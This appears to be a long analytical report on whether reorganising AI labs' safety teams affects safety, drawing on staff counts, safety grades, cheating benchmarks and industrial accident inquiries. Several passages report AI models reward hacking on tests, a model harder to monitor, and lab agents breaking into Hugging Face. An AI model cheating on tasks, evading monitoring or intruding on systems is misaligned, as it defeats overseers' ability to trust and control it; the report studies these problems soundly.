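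In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats a tie between colleagues as either broken or whole, when people get to know each other gradually. If ties recovered at a steady rate over the four months, they would average 83% of full strength with moves every year and 67% with moves every six months.

A reorganisation also rarely breaks all of a safety team's working relationships. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president in July 2026, their members could still talk to the same developers, and the relationships most at risk were those with senior executives. The labs' overall rate of about one reorganisation per company per year can't simply go into the table, because many of those changes would not have affected a given safety team.

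### When a move helps

Some working relationships are not worth keeping. A team whose manager has no interest in its work may be much better off with a new manager, because the right executive can bring a lot of money, staff and support.

A move can also give a team earlier access to projects, which was Mark Chen's argument for OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026. The interviews by Ali and colleagues offer some support for this. Interviewees said their advice worked best when they joined a project at the design stage, and one, Gabriel, thought early contact would have prevented most of the anger that late advice caused. A team that has spent years joining projects too late may therefore get on better with developers after a move.

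Merging teams can end duplicated work. Some product teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues made their own decisions about ethics without asking the specialists. This led to repeated work and fixes that missed the cause of the problem, and the specialists sometimes had to start over. But a company can sometimes prevent this without moving people. At one company in the study, the ethics team put its measurements into a central tool that every product team could use, so each team no longer had to build its own.

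Companies can also make teams less dependent on personal ties before moving them. The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed tried naming a contact for each product team, writing working agreements and setting joint targets. Some companies went further and required an ethics review before each release. A new tester then doesn't have to persuade the developers to take part, but still has to find out what they are worried about.

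Moving a team increases its total output only if the company then leaves it alone for long enough. Suppose the team works at half its normal rate for four months after a move, losing two months' work. If its new position then makes it 20% more productive, it needs another ten months to make up the loss, or 14 months in total. A company that reorganises every year would move the team again before then. If the improvement were 50%, the team would make up the loss eight months after the move.

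## Can the effect on safety be measured?

The effect on safety can't yet be measured, at least from outside the labs. Researchers and reporters have counted safety staff, research papers, days of testing, and how often finished models cheat, and a panel of experts has graded the companies. The results conflict on which labs are doing well. OpenAI, which has dissolved more safety teams than any other lab on the public record, scores best on one of the newest measures and may have the largest safety staff.

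### Counting safety staff

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and that about 16 of them were left in August 2024, three months after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff grew from 770 in late 2023 to 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. These figures suggest that the share of staff working on long-term risks fell from about 4% to less than 1%.

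Kokotajlo had already left and was a critic of the company, so his estimate was an informed guess. Obsolete later overstated the drop, writing that more than half of these employees had gone, but a fall from 30 to 16 is 47%.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, gave a much larger number when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. He said about 200 people there worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, The Verge Today's copy of The Verge's updates from the trial. Kolter included the people who build guardrails, write the rules for models' behaviour and carry out investigations, most of whom Kokotajlo would have left out, so the larger number doesn't mean that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in under two years. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment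 and AGI Readiness, but a headcount can't show how much of it they had kept.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people work on safety across the industry. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI at roughly 200 and xAI at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind combined, fewer than at OpenAI, even though OpenAI has dissolved the most safety teams. But Mentat points out that nobody has defined what counts as a safety job, and many people at Anthropic and DeepMind do safety research alongside other work.

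The companies could easily settle this question but have chosen not to. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI instead named its teams and their two leaders, Johannes Heidecke, who left in July, and Mia Glaese.

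OpenAI's answer listed Preparedness among its safety teams and projects. Accounts differ on whether the team still exists, though OpenAI told Constantin that it does. A researcher counting teams would record a loss or no change depending on which account they believed, with the same people at work either way.

Job advertisements are easier to count, but they show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs. The research group Epoch AI notes that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. It found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If the companies fill those positions, safety staff will become a smaller share of both workforces even without departures.

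Resignations are a poor substitute for a headcount. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people announced that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Anthropic lost a safety researcher that week, though it is not known to have dissolved a safety team. A few departures do closely follow a dissolution. Rosie Campbell testified in the Musk case that she left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported. Such testimony can show why one person left, but not how many people would have stayed if the teams had not been disbanded.

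### Counting research papers

The institute also counts the safety papers that each company publishes. It started with a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the labs' safety practices, and added papers up to the end of May 2026. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as research on alignment or tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out model cards and research on making models more capable.

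| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

OpenAI published 12 papers in 2024, its highest annual count, even though it dissolved both Superalignment and AGI Readiness that year. Papers take months to write and publish, so some of the 12 probably report work that Superalignment had already finished. The fall to nine in 2025 is consistent with the company then having less research to publish, but it is too small to mean much. If papers appeared at random at a steady rate of about ten a year, the counts for two years would often differ by four or five.

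Anthropic's rise from 11 to 20 is more striking, and Jan Leike's move there from OpenAI may have contributed to it. If so, Anthropic's total includes some of what OpenAI lost, which is bad for OpenAI but not obviously bad for safety research as a whole.

A company can also publish less while doing more safety work. DeepMind's alignment researchers now spend some of their time building their methods into Gemini, work that may never lead to a paper. OpenAI started an alignment blog in December 2025 to share unfinished research sooner, so results it would once have saved for a paper may now appear as short posts. A minor paper also counts the same in the table as one that changes how every lab trains its models.

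### Testing times and system cards

The best-known figure for testing time is the nine days that OpenAI's staff had to test GPT-4o, according to Fortune. OpenAI launched the model while the Superalignment team still existed, just before Sutskever and Leike resigned, so the team's end doesn't explain the short period. No comparable figure exists for earlier models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether nine days was a reduction.

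The institute's survey has newer figures for outside testers. Two companies reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before a launch was more than two weeks, the middle of five possible answers. OpenAI also reported that outside evaluators finished their tests only after many of its own teams were using the model. A long test before the public launch doesn't prevent harm from a model already in use inside the company, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any public launch. The companies answered before OpenAI's July changes and Google's September move, so their answers could serve as a baseline if the institute asks the same questions again.

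The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Testers can run thousands of automated checks overnight, while a laboratory trial with human volunteers takes months. A small update to a familiar model needs less time than a new design. The count also depends on the starting date, because staff may test early versions for months and the final one for only a few days.

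System cards are easier to track, since anyone can compare a card's date with the model's. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model, and that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use it. A few months later xAI released Grok 4 with no card. OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams in the previous year, and Google had moved several. But xAI's missing card has a simpler explanation than reorganisation, because a safety team of two or three people has little time to write a long report.

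Publication dates became less informative in 2026 because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, even if their safety staff are in disarray. A model card published on time may also report tests that were not done on the model people are using. Google told the institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last safety tests and did not mention them in the card's summary.

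### Grades from outside experts

The AI Safety Index combines many such measures into one grade. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Seven experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

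| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |

The 2024 grades come from *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post relaying an IEEE Spectrum article. The winter grades come from the summary the Future of Life Institute published with its latest edition. Kulp (2025) covered the winter edition's very low marks for plans to control future systems in *It's 'kind of jarring'*.

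Anthropic, which has no record of dissolving a safety team, has led every edition in the table. That fits the view that stable teams do better work, but the changes over time fit it less well. OpenAI's grade rose in the year after it dissolved the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth in the first half of 2026, while reassigning thousands of people. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although the only large structural change the institute recorded there was its purchase by SpaceX.

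OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may not reflect its upheavals in early 2026, because its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The grade could have stayed the same if one reviewer had marked one area slightly higher. Since the winter, the institute had also added two indicators, on military use and on serious incidents, and a new expert had joined the panel. Either change could move a score by more than 0.02 even if nothing changed at the company.

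The index also has no grades from before OpenAI dissolved both of its 2024 teams, because the first edition came out later. The latest edition covers evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so it misses OpenAI's July changes and Google's transfer of 90 people in September.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and that it may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. A reorganisation probably does much of its damage to that culture, through the working relationships that the interview studies describe. xAI returned the earlier surveys but not the latest one. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, so part of the fall in xAI's grade may be due to its not responding. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists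 agree it is safe, but a company could disagree with that statement and still test its models carefully.

### How the models behave

If reorganising a lab makes its models less safe, the effect might show in how the models behave. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker covering 17 kinds of test. One measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

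These cheating rates count against the idea that labs which break up their safety teams make worse models. OpenAI has broken up more safety teams than Anthropic, but its model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. Google's high rate fits the idea better, because Google has moved its safety teams repeatedly. But xAI's model also cheated in about half its runs, and xAI had hardly any safety staff to reorganise.

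In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it had tested tried to cheat on its hacking exercises. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that cheating was "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", and not only by how capable the model was. Those techniques included alignment training. Safety staff who have a say in training can therefore affect cheating rates, so it is reasonable to track those rates after a reorganisation.

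#### Why rankings differ

Other tests put the labs in a different order. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published CheatBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. If Muse Spark was second, every OpenAI model in the ranking cheated at least 39% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been too new to include, but the gap between 39% and 0.8% probably also reflects differences in the tasks. A reader who saw only CheatBench could conclude that Anthropic's stability was helping.

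Even within Gray Swan's tracker, the ranking changes with the kind of failure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% of the time against Carbon.

Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. Kolter, the OpenAI director who testified about OpenAI's safety staff, is Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, and Gray Swan lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It is developing new tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's models still ranked among the worst. Outsiders still need to repeat Gray Swan's results, because its chief scientist sits on the board of the top-ranked company.

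#### What a low cheating rate leaves open

A reorganisation could still have harmed safety at OpenAI in ways that these tests would miss. Losing a policy team, or one that studied far more capable future models, might have no effect on how often a 2026 model cheats at an ordinary task. OpenAI could also still be using techniques developed by people who left long ago.

The tests count only the cheating that testers can detect. OpenAI found that the first GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and if later versions share that trait, some of their cheating may go unrecorded. Tests can also miss rare failures. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so even a small rate leads to frequent dishonesty. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% has about a 55% chance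 of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

OpenAI's models also changed quickly, but its reorganisation may not be the reason. Forkast reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested before. OpenAI then put safety under research in July, and by December one of its models had Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate. Mark Chen could cite this as proof that bringing safety and research closer together works. But OpenAI had also just suffered the Hugging Face break-in, which gave it a strong reason to concentrate on reducing cheating, whoever its safety teams reported to.

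### The problem of cause

Even if better figures showed less testing at labs that had dissolved safety teams, the dissolutions might not be the cause. Leaders who care less about safety may be more likely both to dissolve a team and to cut tests.

An invented example of 100 labs, half with cautious leaders and half with hurried ones, shows how strong this effect can be. Cautious leaders have a 20% chance of dissolving a safety team and, separately, a 20% chance of cutting tests. For hurried leaders, both chances are 80%. Fifty labs dissolve a team, 10 cautious and 40 hurried, and 34 of those 50 cut tests. Only 16 of the other 50 labs do. Labs that dissolved a team are therefore more than twice as likely to cut tests, even though dissolving a team had no effect on testing.

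Competition could produce the same pattern even if the leaders didn't differ. Falling behind a rival is the best-supported reason for the labs' reorganisations, and it also encourages them to test less. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near certain danger points, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as an erosion of the whole voluntary system. Anthropic retreated too, so dissolving safety teams can't be necessary to explain the retreat.

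Safety problems can also cause reorganisations. A lab may reorganise in response to a serious incident, which would make reorganisations look dangerous because they cluster around incidents. Reorganisations can also look more helpful than they are. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, which is often followed by a more ordinary one, so a reorganisation in between will seem to have helped.

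### Comparing a lab with one that stayed put

The usual way to deal with some of these problems is to compare two changes. A researcher measures a lab before and after it reorganises, does the same for a lab that did not, and subtracts the second change from the first:

effect = (reorganised lab after − before) − (comparison lab after − before)

Anything that affects both labs equally, such as a new law or stronger competition, then cancels out. The method assumes that without the reorganisation, both labs would have changed by the same amount.

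The paper counts allow a crude test. OpenAI dissolved its two teams in 2024 and published three fewer papers the next year than in 2024. The apparent effect depends almost entirely on which lab OpenAI is compared with.

| Comparison lab | Its change, 2024 to 2025 | Apparent effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +9 | −12 papers |
| Google DeepMind | −2 | −1 paper |
| Meta | −4 | +1 paper |

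The choice of starting year matters as much. Starting from 2023, the last full year before the dissolutions, changes the comparison with DeepMind from a loss of one paper to a gain of 11.

Google, Meta and Anthropic aren't proper comparison labs, either. Google moved safety staff in 2024, and Meta rebuilt its AI organisation in 2025. Anthropic comes closest, but it gained from OpenAI's loss when it hired Leike. If a researcher who writes one paper a year moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the gap between the two labs widens by two papers a year, and the method attributes both to OpenAI's reorganisation.

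A serious measurement would need records that the labs keep private. For each launch, a researcher would need to know which tests the staff had planned, which they ran on the final model and how long they had. They would also need to know what problems testers reported, what managers did about them, and what outsiders later found that the lab had missed. Monthly lists of safety staff, their managers and their compute would show what each reorganisation changed. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could collect some of this, but they arrived four months after the July changes, so earlier figures would have to come from the company's files.

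Even with perfect records, there would be too few frontier labs to measure the effect reliably. Suppose one of five labs dissolves a safety team and then has the worst decline in test results. If the dissolution had no effect, that lab would still have a one in five chance of coming last. To get that chance down to one in 20, the usual standard in statistics, a researcher would need 20 labs. A comparison of three reorganised labs with three stable ones could also meet that standard, but only if all three reorganised labs did worse than all three stable ones, and it may be impossible to find three frontier labs that haven't reorganised.

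Comparing launches within each lab would yield more evidence from the same few companies. A researcher could check whether a lab tested less thoroughly in the months after a safety team moved than it did a year later, under the same chief executive. This controls for lasting differences between labs, but not for events that coincide with a move. At OpenAI in July 2026, the new reporting line, the response to the break-in and the loss of several senior safety staff all happened within weeks of each other, and no statistical method can separate their effects from that one case.

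## What have hazardous industries learned about reorganising, and do AI rules apply it?

Official inquiries into the loss of a British aircraft, an American space shuttle and part of a Texas oil refinery all found that reorganisation had made the people and checks meant to prevent a disaster less effective. Some hazardous industries now assess how a reorganisation would affect safety before carrying it out, a practice called management of change. Britain's nuclear regulator can also order a company to stop a reorganisation. AI regulators have no such power, and the AI rules already in force require much less.

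The investigators had internal records and interviews with managers, which outsiders studying the AI labs mostly lack, so they could trace a decision from one office to the next instead of inferring its effects from staff counts or test scores.

### The Nimrod aircraft

XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he traced the organisational causes back to a 1998 defence review.

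After that review, the Ministry of Defence merged the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force, and the new body had to cut its costs by 20% within about five years. The ministry also stopped organising the work by specialism and set up about 100 project teams, each in charge of one type of equipment for its whole life. To give team leaders more freedom, it removed layers of managers who had audited and checked the teams' work. Haddon-Cave argued that such a change needs stronger safety checks, because a project's leader will naturally concentrate on cost and delivery.

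The ministry weakened the checks instead. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and let full airworthiness audits lapse. George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. His immediate managers had been a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and he did not report to an engineer until 2005. The 2003 letter that set out his duties had 31 paragraphs, and responsibility for airworthiness came last.

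Baber's team was responsible for the Nimrod's written safety case. Baber and a senior colleague were preoccupied with savings and contracts and left much of the work to a safety manager who had too little supervision. The safety case missed the risks that led to the loss of XV230. Two audits, in 2004 and 2005, still praised the team's safety management.

Haddon-Cave called the organisational failures "a significant cause" of the loss, and thought they partly explained the failings of individuals. Reorganisation was only part of the trouble, because the ministry was also cutting budgets, supporting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keeping old aircraft in service for longer than planned. He found it difficult to separate out the effect of each change to the safety system, but had no doubt about their combined effect.

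Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the inquiry had no statutory powers, sat on Ministry of Defence premises and used some of the ministry's staff. Pennington still thought its conclusions, and its naming of people it considered incompetent, left no doubt about its independence.

The government responded to an accident blamed partly on reorganisation by reorganising again, this time to strengthen oversight. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the defence secretary told MPs in December 2009 about the creation of a military aviation authority. A second report on British defence, the Gray report, called for extensive organisational change in the body that buys and supports equipment, according to RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform*.

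### The space shuttle Columbia

In January 2003, foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission told NASA to create a safety office that was independent of its programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Congress's auditors objected to this in 1990, but NASA had not changed it when Columbia was lost.

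In 1996 NASA made matters worse by starting to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced ones took over monitoring the contract, and NASA gave up tens of thousands of required inspections. It also moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters to its centre in Houston, an arrangement it had abandoned after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, called this a safety issue and resigned when NASA went ahead.

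The effects took time to appear. In November 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel found that the streamlining had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a different team warned that the desire to reduce costs was weakening the programme's ability to manage risk. A review soon after a reorganisation can therefore be misleadingly positive, perhaps because people keep their old habits and contacts for a while.

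By 2003 foam had come off so often that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. The team engineers formed to study the foam strike on Columbia had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered that the most compelling reason the two groups communicated poorly. Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly listened and agreed.

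The board found that restructuring the shuttle programme had contributed to the accident, and that the changes of the mid-1990s had made an already troubled safety system weaker and more complex. It also listed other organisational causes, including compromises made to win approval for the shuttle, tight budgets and pressure to meet schedules. The board warned that errors become more likely just after a change, while old and new ways of working compete, and that an organisation loses some of its memory when people and records move.

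### BP's Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that badly managed mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe there.

BP had one refinery in North America in 1998 and five after merging with Amoco and buying ARCO. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how BP disbanded Amoco's central process safety group, whose job was to prevent disasters such as fires and explosions, and passed most of its work to individual business units. In 2001 BP combined the Texas City refinery with four chemical plants. The refinery's process safety staff then reported to a shared services group instead of directly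 to the head of the refinery. BP broke up the combined site in 2003 and 2004 and moved process safety to another department, under a new manager.

The refinery's leaders changed even faster, with nine plant managers after 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen leadership change so often in such a short time.

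BP's rules required a safety review of organisational changes. Managers at Texas City discussed these changes informally but generally skipped the formal review. They reviewed a plan to give control-room operators extra duties, but did not act on the findings effectively. An AI lab that adopted a similar rule could also skip reviews or fail to act effectively on what they found.

An earlier hazard analysis had missed that the tower could overfill and release liquid, so the refinery did not prioritise maintaining the tower's instruments. A strong central safety group might have caught the omission. CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to staff, policy and organisation, but did not estimate by how much. Budget cuts mattered too. After three major accidents at the refinery in 2004, BP executives ordered it to cut a further 25% from its 2005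 budget, according to another CSB document.

The refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average before the explosion, but everyday injuries indicate little about the risk of a rare disaster.

### Reorganisations that end without a disaster

These inquiries all began with a disaster and worked backwards, and nobody holds an inquiry into a reorganisation that went well. Suppose that 80% of large organisations go through a major reorganisation in any five-year period (an invented figure). Even if reorganising had no effect on safety, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three disasters followed one within five years. The timing alone therefore proves little. Details of how a particular change left a particular job undone are better evidence, although investigators who know the outcome may find such links too easily.

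Hospital mergers allow a fairer test, because there are hundreds of them and researchers can compare merged hospitals with others. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 American hospitals that had been bought with 1,986 that had not. Patients' ratings of their care got modestly worse after a purchase, equivalent to a fall from the 50th to about the 41st percentile. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not change significantly.

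So the average hospital merger seems to do little serious harm, which counts against the idea that any reorganisation is dangerous. This is consistent with the inquiries, since a merger may leave the doctors and nurses on a ward where they were, and a disaster at one hospital can barely change an average over hundreds. The danger probably depends on whether the change disturbs the people who control the hazard, which management of change is meant to find out.

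### Assessing a reorganisation in advance

In 2003, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance for sites where an accident could kill many people. It applies to mergers, staff cuts, and changes of key personnel or reporting line. It cites a 1992 fire at the chemical company Hickson & Welch that killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel. Because of a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked manager had organised the job.

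A company that follows the guidance first makes a senior manager responsible for safety during the change. It then maps every relevant task from the old structure to the new one, including emergency duties and informal work, and checks that each person will have enough time and skill. It may also test the new structure against imagined emergencies. Managers are often too committed to a plan, or too busy, to judge it objectively, so HSE advises them to have it reviewed by independent experts from inside or outside the company.

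The company then makes the change in stages. It should already be measuring things like overtime and maintenance backlogs, so that it can tell whether they get worse. Some effects take six months to a year to appear, and managers should be ready to reverse the change if they find a serious risk.

HSE treats the risks of the new structure separately from the risks of moving to it. A company might choose a better structure and still have an accident during the transition, for example by letting experienced staff go before training their replacements. Even a plan to reduce staff usually means more work during the transition.

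A lab could use the same method before moving its dangerous-capability testers to another division. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| Task | What could go wrong | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Getting early versions of a model | Developers stop sending them | The testers have received one under the new arrangement |
| Rerunning old jailbreaks | The only person who knows how stays behind | A second person has run them |
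| Learning about new training methods | Testers lose access to the developers' discussions | Testers keep the same access |
| Running an urgent test | Two divisions dispute the compute | The testers have a reserved amount |
| Reporting results to the launch forum | Nobody in the new division has a seat | A named tester has a seat |

The imagined emergency could be a worrying test result a week before a launch. If the people in the new structure disagree about who should report it to whom, the lab is not ready to reorganise.

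A review like this could be worthwhile even if it achieved little. Suppose a move loses each member of a 90-person team two months of work, or 15 person-years in total. A review by five people for four weeks would take about 0.4 person-years, so it would save more time than it used if it reduced the loss by 3%. This example leaves out any harm from delaying a good reorganisation.

### When a regulator can stop a reorganisation

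HSE's 2003 sheet is guidance, although HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* calls it core guidance for sites covered by Britain's rules on major accidents. Nuclear companies face a stricter duty. They need a licence to operate a site, and condition 36 of the licence deals with organisational capability. ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the full text. Under it, a company must:

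- provide enough money and staff to operate the site safely;
- control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety;
- classify such changes by their importance to safety, and document why each one is safe;
- halt a change if ONR orders it to, and not restart without ONR's consent.

A company can assess a change only if it knows what it has now. It therefore keeps a "nuclear baseline", a record of the structure, staff and skills it needs to stay safe. According to ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), the baseline should contain every post or role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly.

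The company does the assessment itself, and a change that matters more for safety needs more analysis and challenge. It sends the documents to ONR where appropriate. ONR does not approve every reorganisation, but its inspectors can pick changes from the company's register and check how the company handled them. The duty covers changes to the board and at corporate headquarters, as well as at the reactor site.

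ONR warns its inspectors about "salami slicing", which means splitting a large change into small ones that each get little scrutiny. OpenAI's safety teams reportedly got a new reporting line in March 2026 and another in July, and by August a different senior researcher led the work on each kind of risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI spread out these changes to avoid attention, but a reviewer who looked at each one separately could have approved them all without noticing how much had changed since February.

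Few industries have a rule this strict. The CSB reported a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies covered organisational change in their management-of-change programmes. After Texas City, the CSB asked OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to explicitly require reviews of organisational changes. OSHA replied that its existing rule already covered these changes where they affected things like equipment and procedures, and offered to send its regional offices a memo. The CSB rated this response unacceptable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), because a memo is much less permanent than a regulation and might not survive a legal challenge.

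Britain may also relax its approach. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* reports that ONR is updating its guidance after criticism from a review of nuclear regulation, though the changes so far are unlikely to be radical.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

When David Robinson left OpenAI, he compared AI labs with nuclear plants and aviation, whose hazards are better understood. A refinery's engineers know that the liquid in a tower can burn and roughly how it could escape. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model might cause a catastrophe, so a lab would find it harder to choose the right emergencies to rehearse. But a lab can still map its tasks, recording who runs each test and who can stop a launch, without knowing every danger.

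Nuclear technology also changes slowly. A reactor may run for decades, while a lab may need new tests for its next model, so a lab's baseline written in January could be out of date by summer. ONR already allows for some of this by accepting more flexible arrangements at companies that are still building a plant, and simpler ones at less hazardous sites. A lab could likewise check minor changes in a day and save the full review for those that affect a safety team's managers, access or budget.

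Safety can also depend on reorganising quickly. After a serious incident, a lab may need to put someone new in charge of security that afternoon, and a rule that made it wait for a review would do harm. The lab could instead make the urgent change first and assess it within a few weeks.

The largest difference is that a nuclear company needs a licence to operate, while an AI lab can train and release a model without one. Nuclear regulators also employ specialists in how organisations fail. To stop a lab from dissolving a safety team, a government would need a new law and officials who could tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

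There is also little proof that management of change prevents accidents. HSE's guidance gives no figures for accidents prevented by such reviews, and CSB's conclusion about Texas City is a judgement about one case. The main argument for using it in AI is that it requires few resources and addresses a failure that investigators have found repeatedly.

### What the AI rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe in it their "internal governance practices" for making sure it is carried out. They do not have to name a responsible person or provide adequate resources. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A reorganisation triggers this duty only if they have to rewrite the framework.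 Google DeepMind's framework is so vague about who does what that Google could probably have moved its 90 people without changing it.

Two other parts of SB 53 could matter after a reorganisation. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, so a company that still described a team it had dissolved could break the law. The law also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report dangers internally. A safety researcher with something to report might lose the law's whistleblower protection if the company moved them to product work.

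The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assign responsibility for the most serious risks at every level, from the board to operational teams. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and compute. These requirements come closer than any of the other rules to the first duty in the nuclear licence.

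The code also deals with independence. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, it makes a senior executive who does not also run research or product development responsible for supporting and monitoring its risk management. OpenAI's safety teams report to executives who run research, so OpenAI would need to give this role to someone else or show in another way that it complies.

Each company's framework must describe how it has allocated these responsibilities, and the company must send any update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Regulators may therefore hear about a major reorganisation, but only after it happens and only if it changes the description. Moving a team from one vice president to another might not change it.

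| Duty | Nuclear licence condition 36 | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who is responsible | Yes, in the baseline | Only general governance practices | Yes, at each level |
| Provide adequate resources | Yes | No | Yes, including compute |
| Assess a reorganisation beforehand | Yes, if it may affect safety | No | No express duty |
| Tell someone about it | The regulator, where appropriate | The public, if the framework changes materially | The AI Office, if the framework changes |
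| Halt it if the regulator objects | Yes | No | No |

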